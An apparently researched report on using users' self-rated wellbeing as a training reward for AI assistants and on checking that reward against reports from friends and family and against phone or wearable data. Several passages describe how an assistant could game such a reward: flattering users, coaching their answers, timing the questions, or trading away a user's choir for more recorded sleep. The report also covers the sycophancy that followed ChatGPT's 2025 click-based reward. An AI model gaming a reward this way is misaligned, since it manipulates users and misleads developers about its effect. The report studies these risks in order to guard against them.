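# Checking self-reported wellbeing against informant reports and behavioral markers when it is used as a reward

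## Why a wellbeing reward needs a second source

Self-reported wellbeing is a person's own rating of their life or feelings. Psychologists have collected such ratings for decades, and statistics offices now do too. By 2023, close to 90% of OECD countries asked about life satisfaction in national household surveys (OECD, 2025). Some researchers now propose training AI assistants on these ratings, with a higher reward when users later say their lives are going better. An assistant trained this way could learn to improve users' lives, but it could also learn to raise their ratings without improving their lives.

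A cross-check compares the answers with a second source to catch this. That source may be an informant report, in which a friend, partner or parent rates the user's wellbeing, or a behavioral marker, which is recorded behavior such as sleep length, steps or hours spent with other people.

### What the questions ask

The OECD's guidelines for official surveys divide subjective wellbeing into life evaluation, affect and eudaimonia (the sense that one is competent, growing and doing something worthwhile). A wellbeing reward would most naturally use the first two.

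The usual form of life evaluation is life satisfaction, a person's overall judgment of how well their life is going. The OECD recommends a scale from 0 for "not at all satisfied" to 10 for "completely satisfied". Psychologists also use the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which has five statements. *Intake of Raw Fruits and Vegetables Is Associated With Better Mental Health* gives "In most ways, my life is close to ideal" as an example. Respondents rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, so total scores run from 5 to 35.

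Affect means pleasant and unpleasant feelings, as they occur or over a stated period. A company survey used in *Are the benefits of prosocial spending and buying time moderated by age* asked people how often in the past 24 hours they had felt "positive, happy, or joyful" and, in a separate question, "negative, sad, or unpleasant". The OECD favors both the short period and the separate questions. Longer periods introduce memory errors, and a person can have strong feelings of both kinds in one day.

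### From a rating to a reward

Reinforcement learning scores a system's behavior with a number, called the reward, and adjusts the system to make high-scoring behavior more likely. For chatbots, the reward is usually based on raters' comparisons of candidate replies, so training shifts the model toward the kind of reply they prefer.

A wellbeing reward could work as follows. The user rates their life satisfaction before they start using the assistant and again some weeks later, and the difference becomes the reward for the conversations in between. Write each rating as S = W + B, where W is wellbeing and B is everything else that shifts the answer. The reward is then

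ΔS = ΔW + ΔB

and only the sum enters training. A one-point gain in B pays exactly as much as a one-point gain in W. Where B varies at random it averages out over many users, at the price of slower learning. The trouble lies in any part of B that the assistant's own behavior can move, because training will favor whichever term is cheaper to raise.

Something similar may already have happened with a cruder rating. In an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward signal. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with and flattered users without good reason, and OpenAI withdrew it. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the sycophancy. The role of the clicks is therefore unconfirmed. They also measured whether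 users liked a reply, not how their lives were going.

### How an answer can rise while the life does not

Passing mood is the oldest worry about self-reported wellbeing, but it alone is a weak reason to add a second source. *Mood, Misattribution, and Judgments of Well-Being* tested its influence by asking 61 students for vivid descriptions of a recent happy or sad event and, in a second experiment, by interviewing 84 people. These experiments became the standard evidence that a good mood raises a person's rating of their whole life. Replications with larger samples mostly found no significant effect, and the effects they did find were much smaller. *What Do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean?*, a handbook chapter, concludes that people have fairly stable ideas of how happy they are and that their judgments somewhat resist priming.

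There is better evidence that answers depend on how the questions are asked. *Effect of Item Order on Certain Psychometric Properties* recounts an experiment in which people rated their happiness in general and their happiness with dating. The two answers correlated at 0.16 when the general question came first and at 0.55 when the dating question came first (0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). Wording also matters. In a survey of 22 countries, *Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures* found a correlation of 0.69 between happiness and life satisfaction, but only 0.57 between happiness and a question asking people to place their life on a ladder. Indonesians tended to score themselves lower on the ladder than on the other two questions, while Swedes tended to score themselves higher on it.

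The most useful current estimate of the size of such effects comes from Myanmar. In *How happy are you?*, Tauseef, Lambrecht and colleagues used a large phone survey that randomly placed the happiness questions at the beginning or the end. Respondents who got them at the end were 7 percentage points more likely to report being happy. Because the order was random, the difference came from the placement of the questions rather than from respondents' lives. In *Is subjective wellbeing too subjective?*, Tauseef, Headey and Lambrecht (2025) call the impact large. Myanmar was in crisis at the time, so the figure may not carry over to chatbot users elsewhere.

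Self-reported wellbeing can also rise because of when the ratings are taken. *The temporal dynamics of the association between daily physical activity* collected daily ratings over twelve months and found that life satisfaction was lowest on Mondays and highest on Saturdays. A system that took its first rating on a Monday and its second on a Saturday would record an improvement it did not cause.

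The wish to please, or at least to seem well, can also raise self-reported wellbeing. The OECD reports that people give higher ratings over the phone than in person, and the lowest on the web, though the web differences may be small. This pattern is consistent with people inflating their answers for a human listener, but it doesn't prove that they do. It also doesn't show how much users would inflate their answers when an assistant asks about its own effect on them. The OECD believes good questionnaire design reduces social desirability bias but doesn't correct its subtler forms.

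These effects could be larger when wellbeing reports are used as a reward. Survey designers try to keep them small by putting wellbeing questions near the start, after neutral questions about age or household, and by keeping the wording fixed. Training on the answers tends to enlarge them, because whatever the assistant does to raise the answers earns reward and becomes more common. A conversation with the assistant can also run for several weeks before the user is asked about wellbeing, far longer than a survey module.

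A sincere answer can also mislead. Someone who has just had a comforting talk does feel better, but *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026) separates such passing emotion from the capabilities that a user keeps across future situations. It argues that a strategy optimized for immediate relief can work against those capabilities. The paper presents its model of repeated sessions as an illustration and does not measure how common the problem is.

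### The proposal for a long-term wellbeing mode

The obvious remedy for fleeting relief is to wait before asking users about their wellbeing. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that providers of large language models offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode optimized for long-term wellbeing. They would keep ordinary preference training for coding, summaries and other work that users can judge immediately. They define wellbeing as the extent to which an interaction supports a person's functioning and life outcomes over the longer run. They give childbirth and hard exercise as examples of short-term pain that is compatible with a good life, and they would look at outcomes such as regret, progress toward goals and the state of relationships.

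Anderson and colleagues would first use opt-in follow-ups, days or weeks later, for evaluation, and would train on them only "where validated". To evaluate a whole study, they name the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, a questionnaire on several dimensions of flourishing, alongside outcomes specific to the decision in question. Both questionnaires are self-reports. Waiting some weeks lets momentary relief fade, but it doesn't correct for bias from a user who has grown fond of the assistant and wants it to do well.

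Anderson and colleagues begin their account of training with a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a fine answer once, but repeated over weeks it can delay an honest look at the situation, and rating replies one at a time will never penalize that. The researchers describe three kinds of training signal that might, each harder to obtain than the last. The easiest is a score for individual replies based on features that psychology links to wellbeing, such as whether the reply invites the user to take another person's perspective. With more effort, developers can train a value model to predict from part of a conversation how it will turn out, and use the predictions as interim reward. The hardest is a comparison of whole trajectories that favors conversations that ended in less regret or greater clarity, because developers must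 wait for people to report those outcomes.

The interim rewards use potential-based shaping. The developer assigns each state of the conversation a value Φ and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at every step, where γ discounts later rewards. The model gets feedback earlier, and the best policy stays the same because the added terms cancel over a whole conversation except at the ends. Anderson and colleagues note that this helps to assign credit but not to specify the goal. If the final questionnaire rewards the wrong thing, shaping will lead the model to it faster.

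The paper also addresses the objection that long-term follow-ups are noisy and sparse and invite surveillance. It replies that developers already optimize for engagement and retention, which shape people's lives too and which nobody audits, and that outcome signals should be opt-in, minimal and protective of privacy. A second source is hard to keep minimal, since every cross-check means more data, often about more people. But the paper's most serious examples support having one. They are press reports of users who gradually became delusional over weeks of chatting. In some of these cases, spouses and friends called emergency services. People close to the user had noticed sleep loss and withdrawal that no rating of single replies would have caught.

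### What developers have said

Outsiders can't easily tell whether any company already trains on delayed wellbeing ratings. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) announces better measurement of long-term usefulness, beyond whether a user liked the answer, but doesn't mention training on follow-ups. It does say that OpenAI looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. A return visit is behavior rather than a self-report, but users who depend on the product come back just as reliably as users who benefit from it. In a research project with the MIT Media Lab, OpenAI has also studied how emotional use of chatbots affects wellbeing.

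Slingshot AI, a New York start-up, comes closer with its mental health chatbot Ash. *Training Ash, Slingshot AI's foundation LLM for psychology*, a page by the company's cloud provider Nebius, lists the components of the reward. A reward model trained on thousands of comparisons by clinical experts gets the most weight. The rest comes from a general language model acting as judge and from users' session ratings, their returns to the app and cues in their language. In a release on Business Wire, Slingshot describes "both immediate and longer-term signals" and says that signals come from the conversation. Nebius mentions no delayed wellbeing questionnaire and no report from anyone who knows the user. It cites a ten-week trial in which 76% of users reported fewer symptoms of depression, but it mentions no comparison group, and people in distress often improve over ten weeks anyway.

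Hume AI, which makes voice assistants, has gone furthest toward using a signal other than ratings. The blog post *I'm hopeful but wary of "empathic" AI* quotes the company as saying it trained its model "to optimize for positive expressions like happiness and satisfaction". Vocal expressions of happiness are a behavioral marker, but Hume used them as the training target. A cross-check would compare them with what users report. These statements don't show what Anthropic, Google and Meta do.

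### Three uses, and what each demands

Developers could use a second source in validation, in an audit, or in the reward itself. Validation happens once, before any training. Researchers give the questionnaire to a sample of users, collect the second source for the same people, and see how well the two agree. An audit comes after training. Developers randomly assign some users to the new model and others to the old one, then compare how both measures change. If self-reports rise with the new model while friends' ratings stay flat, developers need to find out why. They can stop a release because of the result, but they never use it as reward. The boldest option is to include the second source in the reward, for instance as a weighted sum of the rise in the user's rating and the rise in a friend's.

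The OECD rejects proxy responses in official surveys because it holds that data on subjective wellbeing should come only from the person concerned. That rule guards against a relative's answer replacing the user's, whereas a cross-check keeps the user's answer and adds other evidence to it.

Validation depends on whether people who rate their lives highly also look well off in the second source. A measure's validity coefficient is its correlation with the wellbeing it stands for, and the square of that coefficient is the share of its variance that is valid. Nobody can observe wellbeing directly, but if two sources have independent errors, their correlation should equal the product of their validity coefficients. With coefficients of 0.8 and 0.6, the sources would correlate at only 0.48, even though 64% of the variance in the better source would be valid. This calculation depends heavily on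 the errors being independent. If a user tells everyone that things are going wonderfully when they aren't, a friend's rating will share the error in the user's own report, which raises the agreement without making either source more accurate.

An audit needs more than agreement across people, because it concerns change within one person. If sociable people report higher life satisfaction than solitary people, time spent in company will correlate with self-reports across people. But a given person's rating might not rise in weeks when they see more of their friends. If it doesn't, a lack of change in their time with others is weak evidence of whether the assistant helped. People may also change what they mean by a 7 from one year to the next.

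A source used in the reward must meet an even stricter requirement, which is to stay informative once a system is trained to raise it. Validation samples measure agreement among people whom no system was pushing toward a higher score. Two measures agree there because wellbeing affects both. Training adds an influence that may change one or both measures without changing wellbeing, whether by flattering the user, coaching the answer or choosing when to ask. A source used only for auditing faces less of this pressure, although some of it will return if developers keep discarding models until one passes.

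### Markers that cause wellbeing and markers that follow from it

How well a behavioral marker holds up under that pressure depends on whether it is a cause of wellbeing, an effect of it, or both. Sleep is mainly a cause, since a run of bad nights makes most people feel worse. Smiling is mainly an effect. Time with friends is both, because it improves people's mood and people in a low mood withdraw. The division is rough, since low mood also disrupts sleep, but it shows where each marker can go wrong.

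Rewarding an assistant for raising one cause of wellbeing can lower the user's wellbeing if the assistant does it by reducing another cause. For example, an assistant's reward might include the hours of sleep recorded by the user's watch. The user sleeps six and a half hours a night and sings in a choir three evenings a week. The assistant persuades her to drop the choir and go to bed earlier, and the watch soon shows seven and a half hours. If the extra hour adds 0.3 points to her life satisfaction on the 0-to-10 scale and losing the choir takes away 0.8, she is half a point worse off, even though the extra sleep is good for her. The marker still improves because the watch does not record the loss of the choir.

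An effect of wellbeing, such as smiling, is easier to fake than a cause, such as sleep, because a joke can make someone smile without changing anything else in their life. But in an audit, where the model isn't trained to raise the marker, an effect can reflect more kinds of improvement than a cause can. A new job or a mended friendship should make someone smile more often, while a sleep record misses any improvement that doesn't affect sleep. Time with other people is a marker with both weaknesses, since it can be faked and can miss improvements elsewhere in life. A user may spend more evenings out because her life has improved, or because the assistant has filled her calendar with dinners she dreads.

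## Reports from friends, partners and family

Informant reports can include things that behavioral markers miss. A friend at dinner may notice that the user would rather be at home, which a count of evenings out can't show.

Informants have an advantage over users as judges of an assistant. They take no part in the conversations, so flattery or a well-timed question can't directly influence their ratings. But they see only part of the user's life and hear about much of the rest from the user.

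### How researchers collect informant reports

Most informant questionnaires are self-report questionnaires with the pronouns changed. Chrystal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Participant versus informant reports of changes in social, emotional, and financial functioning*, gave the Satisfaction with Life Scale to older adults in an exercise program and to people close to them. The informants gave their own view of the participant by rating statements such as "So far they have gotten the important things they want in life".

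Other researchers ask informants to guess what the person would answer. Zou, Schimmack and Gere (2013), in *The Validity of Well-Being Measures*, told informants to take the other person's perspective, so a student rating her father judged the statement "In most ways my father thinks that his life is close to his ideal". Personality researchers who compared the two methods found that informants' ratings agreed with self-reports about equally well under both, although average scores differed.

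Whether informants give their own view or guess the user's answer matters more when their reports are used as a cross-check. Suppose a user exaggerates how well she is doing, and her brother knows it. He would rate her a 5 himself, but if researchers ask him to guess her answer, he says 8 because he knows she will. The guess agrees better with her report but is useless for finding the exaggeration. His own view has a weakness too, since he may think poorly of a life that suits her. A sensible question would be how well he thinks her life matches what she wants from it.

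Researchers also try to stop people from agreeing on their answers beforehand. Zou and colleagues put family members in separate rooms. Families who took part at home had to work apart, avoid discussing their answers and seal them in envelopes signed across the flap. Chrystal and colleagues interviewed informants by telephone. A company with thousands of users could do little of this, and it would also need each informant's consent. Many users would have no informant. Of the 273 people in the exercise study, 117 had an informant who answered at the start, and only 84 informants answered again at the end.

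### How closely informants and self-reports agree

Zou and colleagues compare their results with a 2009 meta-analysis, which pooled 81 correlations from 44 independent samples with 8,897 people in total. The average correlation between self-ratings and informant ratings of wellbeing was 0.42. If the ratings follow a bell curve, self-ratings and informant ratings would rank two randomly chosen people in the same order about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

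Self-reports and informant reports agreed more on life satisfaction and happiness than on positive affect, and least on negative affect. This may be because friends know about things that affect life satisfaction, such as a person's job and marriage, while people can hide a bad mood. Older people agreed with their informants more than younger people did, so a company whose users are mostly young should expect informant reports to be a weaker check. Agreement was also higher when researchers used several informants or several questions, because random errors then partly cancel out.

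*Would the Real Loneliness Please Stand Up?* found that people's self-ratings and their partners' ratings of them mostly correlated at 0.42 to 0.55 on multi-item loneliness scales, but at only 0.22 on a single direct question. The person's own answer to that question still correlated at 0.42 to 0.44 with most of the longer scales the partner had filled in, so the weak point was the partner's one-question rating. A developer who texts a friend a single question should expect a similar drop in agreement.

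Wellbeing is not unusually hard for other people to judge. *The Self-esteem Stability Scale (SESS) for Cross-Sectional Direct Assessment of Self-esteem Stability* reports an agreement of 0.42 between partners on self-esteem and cites a meta-analysis of 28 studies that put romantic partners' accuracy about each other's personality at 0.43. Figures for wellbeing vary. In *Personality and Life-Satisfaction*, Schimmack reports 0.50 among 300 pairs, even though they rated only a single item, "I am happy with my life". He describes this agreement as slightly higher than in other studies.

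Friends and partners take time to become useful informants. Schneider, Schimmack and Petrican studied 922 people in pairs of friends or romantic partners and found that agreement on life satisfaction grew mainly during the first three years. By then it had reached 90% of its estimated maximum, a correlation of 0.34. *An other perspective on personality* (2010), which combines ratings of 44,178 people, found that seeing someone often improves accuracy, but that large improvements require intimacy. Intimacy helped most with traits that are hard to see from outside, such as emotional stability. A close friend who lives in another city may therefore be a better informant than a colleague who sees the person every day.

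### Estimating validity without a gold standard

Researchers can't determine from agreement alone how accurate either source is, and they have no better instrument to test the sources against. Psychologists address this problem by comparing at least three sources.

As long as the errors are independent of wellbeing and of one another, each correlation is the product of two validity coefficients (v):

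r(self, friend) = v(self) × v(friend)

r(self, parent) = v(self) × v(parent)

r(friend, parent) = v(friend) × v(parent)

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third removes the friend and the parent:

v(self)² = r(self, friend) × r(self, parent) / r(friend, parent)

The left side is the share of valid variance in the self-report. With only two sources there would be one equation and two unknowns.

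In an invented example, self-reports correlate 0.42 with friends' reports and 0.40 with parents' reports, and friends' and parents' reports correlate 0.36 with each other. The share of variance in the self-report that is valid is then (0.42 × 0.40) / 0.36, or 47%, and its validity coefficient is the square root of 0.47, or 0.68.

Now suppose that users tell their friends, but not their parents, the same rosy story that they tell the questionnaire. The friend's error then resembles the user's, and the correlation between their reports rises from 0.42 to 0.52. The formula gives 0.52 × 0.40 / 0.36, or 58%. The self-report is no more accurate than before, but its estimated valid variance has risen by 11 percentage points. A correlation of only 0.17 between the two errors is enough to produce this rise.

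Error that the friend and the parent share has the opposite effect. If they often talk about the user and settle on a common view of her, their ratings agree more with each other but no more with hers, so the formula underestimates the valid variance in her report. The table compares the three cases, with the true valid variance fixed at the values in the first column.

| | Independent errors | Self and friend share error | Friend and parent share error |
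|---|---|---|---|
| r(self, friend) | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| r(self, parent) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| r(friend, parent) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Estimated valid variance, self | 47% | 58% | 37% |
| Estimated valid variance, friend | 38% | 47% | 48% |
| Estimated valid variance, parent | 34% | 28% | 44% |

Three sources aren't enough to tell which case applies, because their three correlations determine the three validity coefficients exactly, with no correlation left over for a test. Adding a fourth source, such as a colleague, allows one. If all errors are independent, r(self, friend) × r(parent, colleague) must equal r(self, parent) × r(friend, colleague), because both are the product of the same four coefficients. If the colleague's validity coefficient is 0.5, both products are about 0.12. When self and friend share error as above, the first product rises to about 0.15 and the second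 doesn't change. The test can still miss an error common to all four sources.

### A study of 335 families

Zou and colleagues applied this reasoning to real families, using a larger model. They recruited 335 students at the University of Toronto who lived with both biological parents. The students and their parents, 1,005 people in all, each rated themselves and the other two. The questionnaires asked about the past six months and covered life satisfaction, positive affect, negative affect, and satisfaction with six areas of life, such as work and friendships.

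The researchers then fitted a structural equation model, which estimates unobserved causes from the correlations among observed ratings. The unobserved cause here was wellbeing, which they define as the match between a person's actual life and their ideal life. About one third of the variance in one person's rating on one measure was valid, meaning that it reflected wellbeing, with estimates from 29% to 38% across measures. For example, a self-rating of life satisfaction had a coefficient of 0.60 as a measure of life satisfaction, and life satisfaction had a coefficient of 0.96 as a measure of wellbeing. The product of the two is 0.58, and its square is about 33%.

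The 2009 meta-analysis suggests a slightly higher share of valid variance, 42% in each source. This follows from the correlation of 0.42 between self-reports and informant reports, if the two are equally valid and their errors are independent. If each source has a correlation of v with actual wellbeing, their correlation with each other is v², which is also the share of valid variance in each.

An audit needs many users because only a third of the variance in a single rating is valid. If a new model raises wellbeing by half a standard deviation over the old one, a single rating with a validity coefficient of 0.58 would show a difference of only 0.29 standard deviations. Detecting that difference would take about three times as many users as a perfect measure would need. This calculation assumes that the new model changes wellbeing but not the measurement error, which is what the audit is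 meant to test.

Zou and colleagues also found that informants were about as accurate as the people they rated. A model in which every rater had the same validity fitted the data well. It also scored better than a model in which validity could differ between raters, on a standard criterion that penalizes unnecessary complexity. The researchers call this surprising, given how subjective wellbeing is.

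Informants also have the advantage that several can rate the same person. Zou and colleagues combined the four measures into an index and calculated its correlation with the wellbeing factor in their model. The correlation was 0.62 for self-ratings, 0.77 for the average of three informants, and 0.81 for all four raters together. A simple calculation gives nearly the same results for three and four raters. If one third of the variance in each rating is valid and the errors are independent, the valid share for an average of k ratings is k/(k + 2). This share is 50% for two raters, 60% for three and 67% for four. The correlation is the square root of the share, which is 0.77 for three raters and 0.82 for four. Each additional informant adds less than the one before, so users who can't recruit many informants lose little accuracy.

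However, each family in the study had three members, so each person had two informants rather than three. The model treated the absent ratings as missing data, and the figures of 0.77 and 0.81 are its predictions.

The parents' ratings also cast doubt on whether the errors are independent. When rating the same person, mothers and fathers agreed with each other more than either agreed with a student. Poor judgment by the students doesn't explain this, because their ratings of their parents matched the parents' self-ratings better than parents' ratings matched the self-ratings of the people they judged. Zou and colleagues conclude that parents probably share a bias. If a student's only informants are both parents, the last column of the table above applies, and the shared bias would make the student's own report look less valid than it is. The researchers recommend combining parents with friends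 in future work and present their estimates as a first attempt.

Friends might also need different questions than family members. In the families Zou and colleagues studied, one overall judgment of life satisfaction was about as valid as the average over six areas of life. An earlier study that used friends as informants had found the average more valid. The researchers suggest that family members may find the overall question easier than friends do. If so, a developer who relies on friends would do better to ask about work, health and relationships separately.

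### Halo and other sources of shared error

Informants often let their general impression of someone influence every specific rating, a bias known as halo. A man who admires his wife may rate her as more cheerful, healthier and more satisfied with her job than she is. Zou and colleagues found signs of halo in their data, where ratings of different things by one person correlated more strongly than ratings by different people. Their model included a separate bias factor for each rater to account for this, and the bias was about equally large whether people rated themselves or others.

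Halo makes good and bad feelings look more opposed than they are, because an informant who admires someone overrates their good feelings and underrates their bad ones. Gere and Schimmack (2010), in *A Multi-Occasion Multi-Rater Model of Affective Dispositions and Affective Well-Being*, suspect that informants are especially prone to this bias. They cite earlier work in which informant ratings exaggerated the negative correlation between positive and negative affect. If a friend's ratings improve on every question at once, a developer should hesitate to count this as several independent improvements.

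According to the psychology blog Replication Index, passing mood can't explain why people's ratings of their own life satisfaction stay so stable over time, but a lasting halo could still distort them. Asking the same person again wouldn't expose this bias, but an informant's rating might, unless the informant has adopted the person's rosy view.

A halo effect is a problem in an audit mainly when it grows during the study, because a constant one drops out when developers subtract the first rating from the second. A user enthusiastic about her new assistant may tell her friends how much it has helped, and their ratings may rise with hers. An assistant that learned to encourage such talk would be influencing the informants' ratings as well as her own.

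The suspicion that people flatter themselves in self-reports has weak support, at least for personality. If people generally did this, they would rate themselves more favorably than others rate them. *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports* compared the two kinds of ratings in 152 samples with 33,033 people and found almost no difference on average, although strangers rated people more harshly than people rated themselves. These were ratings of traits such as conscientiousness, and nobody was training a system to raise them.

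### Feelings that other people can't see

The estimate that a third of a self-rating is valid assumes that variance shared by raters is valid and variance unique to one rater is error, as Schimmack explains in his study of personality. This assumption makes self-reports look less valid than they are, because some of what only the user reports is true. Suppose 47% of the variance in self-reports reflects wellbeing that friends and parents can also see, and another 15% reflects real sadness or contentment that people keep to themselves. The three-source formula would give 47%, but the correct figure is 62%.

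The finding that informants judge a person's wellbeing as accurately as the person does applies only to the part of wellbeing that family members can judge together. Nobody knows how much of wellbeing only the person can observe, because measuring that part would require a second source that could observe it too.

Partners notice some private feelings. Agreement on one of the loneliness scales rose from 0.55 to 0.68 after the researchers corrected for the scale's unreliability. But people can hide a great deal even from those closest to them. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg's parents, best friend and therapist did not know how severe her distress was before her death in 2025, though she had confided in ChatGPT for months. Any of them would have wrongly rated her distress as milder than she had described it to the chatbot. One case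 can't show how common this is, but people may well tell a chatbot the very things they keep from their friends.

Informants sometimes notice problems that the person can't. Chrystal and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of healthy older adults in which informants' complaints about a person's memory and thinking predicted later mild cognitive impairment better than the person's own complaints did. This kind of illness impairs the ability to notice it. Users who become delusional over weeks of chatting may also be unable to notice their condition, which fits press reports in which spouses and friends raised the alarm.

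Doctors and researchers also rely on other people's ratings when someone is too ill or disabled to answer. These proxy ratings of quality of life can differ systematically from what the person would say. *Child and Adult Factors Related to Quality of Life in Adults with Autism* compared informants' answers on a World Health Organization questionnaire with those of autistic adults who could answer for themselves. Informants rated physical, psychological and social quality of life 0.57 to 0.73 standard deviations lower. Ratings of people's surroundings, such as housing and transport, hardly differed between the two groups.

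Only 22 adults answered for themselves, whereas informants rated up to 49, so the two averages describe partly different people. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because informants rated the adults who couldn't answer much like the others. Autism isn't an illness, and informants may judge cancer or dementia differently. Still, the result is a reason to compare changes in ratings rather than their levels. A mother who always rates her son's social life two points below his own rating can still report accurately whether it has improved.

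### Ratings of a whole life and ratings of a day

Informants have an easier task when they rate a person's life as a whole, because they can draw on years of acquaintance. Zou and colleagues found, as the meta-analysis had, that self-reports and informant reports agree more on satisfaction than on positive and negative feelings. Their ratings of feelings covered six months, whereas an informant rating a single day may have only one phone call to go on.

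Partners can follow some day-to-day shifts in each other's behavior. For *Filling gaps in the nomological networks for dominance and affiliation*, 210 people in couples rated their own and their partner's observable behavior over 21 days. They agreed moderately to strongly about affiliation, meaning warm and friendly behavior, both on who was warmer on average and on when a person was warmer than usual. They didn't agree at all about dominance.

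People have to guess more about feelings, and they often guess from how they feel themselves. *Couples' Perceptions of Each Other's Daily Affect* (2019) separates three things that can make a partner's rating match the other person's own. Empathic accuracy means the partner picks up how the other person feels. Assumed similarity means the partner projects their own feelings onto the other person. Indirect accuracy occurs when this projection is right because the two feel alike.

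Suppose a couple's moods correlate at 0.4 from day to day, and the husband rates his wife's mood by reporting his own. His ratings will correlate with hers at 0.4 even though he has noticed nothing about her. If an assistant then improves her mood but not his, his ratings will stay flat, and a developer using them to check hers would wrongly conclude that her reports were inflated.

A further obstacle is that an informant's general view of a person can bias their report of a particular period. In their own study, Gere and Schimmack asked 97 married couples to record their feelings on handheld computers six times a day for two weeks. Each spouse also rated how they and their partner felt in general at the start, and how both had felt during the two weeks at the end. The general and two-week ratings shared something that came from the rater rather than the feelings, whether people were rating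 themselves or their spouse. For example, a husband who regards his wife as cheerful may report that she had a cheerful fortnight when she had a mixed one.

Fixed impressions are a problem for audits. A friend who places all her acquaintances correctly on the scale but never revises her opinion would do well in validation but record no change in anyone. Researchers have tried to avoid this by asking more often. *Complementing Human Behavior Assessment by Leveraging Personal Ubiquitous Devices and Social Links* evaluates a method that collects peers' observations by smartphone in the moment. Asking about today makes it harder for the friend to fall back on a general impression, but it means bothering her more often.

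### Whether informants notice change

In 2013 Zou and colleagues knew of no study that had compared self-ratings and informant ratings around events that change wellbeing, such as marriage, divorce or unemployment. The closest thing to an audit of a wellbeing assistant is a trial of PEACH, an app for changing personality traits. In *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention*, Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues (2021) tested the app with 1,523 people. Participants chose a trait to strengthen or weaken, and a chatbot gave them information, feedback and encouragement for three months. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to wait a month before starting.

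After coaching, people who wanted to increase a trait reported a change of 0.52 standard deviations in the desired direction, and their friends, relatives and partners reported a change of 0.35. Among people who wanted to decrease a trait, the self-reported change was 0.58, but observers reported only 0.22, which was not statistically significant. Both the self-reported and the observed changes lasted at least three months after the coaching ended.

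The observers confirmed about two thirds of the reported increases and less than half of the reported decreases. Participants had chosen their goal and worked on it for months, so they may have overstated their progress. But observers may also have missed real change, particularly in participants trying to decrease a trait. Most of these participants wanted to reduce negative emotionality (anxiety, sadness and irritability). A person can feel calmer without looking any different, whereas someone who becomes more outgoing does so in front of friends. The trial can't separate these explanations.

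It also has no untreated group for the full three months, because the people on the waiting list began coaching after one month. Participants recruited their own observers, who may have known what the participants were trying to change and looked for it.

The evidence from observers is even weaker when split by goal. Olaru, Stieger and colleagues (2022), in *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, reanalyzed the 552 participants who completed the final questionnaire. They compared people who wanted less negative emotionality, more conscientiousness or more extraversion with participants who had chosen a different trait. Participants aiming for extraversion reported becoming much more sociable, and those aiming for conscientiousness moderately more organized and productive. Observers generally reported small changes that were not statistically significant.

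This doesn't overturn the original result, since each group was small, with 110 to 168 participants, and only 342 of the 552 participants had usable observer ratings, even though the researchers had asked everyone to recruit at least three observers. The observers who responded were close to the participants, averaging 6.24 on a closeness scale from 1 to 7. A company that ran the same kind of audit would have to plan for a similar share of missing ratings, and it could expect close friends to only partly confirm a self-reported improvement.

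Chrystal and colleagues measured wellbeing itself. Participants aged 60 or over exercised under supervision three times a week for 16 weeks, and both they and their informants rated the participants' life satisfaction before and after. Both sets of ratings initially averaged 5.11 on a scale from 1 to 7. Each additional point in an informant's first rating was associated with a 0.17-point increase in the participant's own rating 16 weeks later, but the participant's first rating didn't predict the informant's later one. The informants may have noticed something that the participants recognized only later, but the effect is small and comes from one of many comparisons.

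Participants reported a decline in their financial capacity, such as paying their own bills, while informants reported an improvement. The researchers warn against reading much into this, because the questions were unreliable and they had recoded the informants' answers to fit a yes-or-no format.

The trial provides little evidence on whether informants notice a change in wellbeing. Both groups exercised, at different intensities, so there was no comparison group without the program. Chrystal and colleagues also relate earlier ratings to later ones, whereas an audit needs the correlation between the change in a person's own rating and the change in the informant's. Only 84 informants remained at the end, so that correlation would have been imprecise anyway. An estimate of 0.2, for example, would have had a 95% confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.40.

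## Sleep, activity and movement recorded by phones and wearables

A company has to recruit friends and relatives as informants, and many of them stop answering, but a phone or watch keeps recording for as long as the user carries it. This method, which researchers call passive sensing, collects behavioral markers without asking the user anything. It could give a developer a daily record that starts before a user first opens the assistant and runs for months afterwards, and flattering the user would not inflate the step count. However, it is hard to infer how someone's life is going from hours at home or minutes of walking.

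### From raw signals to an estimate

In *Passive Smartphone Sensors for Detecting Psychopathology* (Ringwald, King and colleagues, 2025), 557 adults ran a sensing app on their own phones for 15 days. The app recorded location every 10 to 30 seconds and movement every second, and logged each call, screen unlock and change in battery level. The researchers summarized these readings as 27 daily variables, such as hours at home, distance traveled, length of outgoing calls and bedtime.

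Some of these daily features are simple totals, while others need a formula. Location entropy measures how evenly people spread their time over the places they visit. If pᵢ is the share of time spent at place i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Normalized entropy is H divided by the logarithm of the number of places, and it runs from 0 to 1. A woman who spends 70% of her time at home, 20% at work and 10% at a gym has a normalized entropy of 0.73. If she goes out less and the shares become 95%, 4% and 1%, it falls to 0.20.

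Many features are estimates. Phone software, for example, infers sleep from hours without movement. Ringwald and colleagues warn that phones measure sleep less accurately than wearables do, and note that each phone's operating system uses its own secret algorithm to tell walking from driving or cycling. Published accuracies for this kind of software are typically above 95%, but nobody outside the companies can check these particular algorithms. An update could change every user's recorded walking overnight. This would bias a simple comparison of last month with this month, but not a randomized audit, because both groups would get the update.

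Missing data can also distort these measures. In the same study, location data were missing on 3% of days and battery data on 30%. Disorganized people may let their phones run out of power more often, and participants who reported more impulsive and irresponsible behavior did keep their batteries at a lower charge. If a user becomes more organized, her record may become more complete, and her averages may shift for that reason alone.

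The last step turns the features into an estimate. In Wang, Azimi and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Prediction from Mobile Sensing Data through LLM-guided Concept Integration*, the researchers compare each person's past seven days with the 28 days before:

z = (mean of last 7 days − mean of previous 28 days) / standard deviation of previous 28 days

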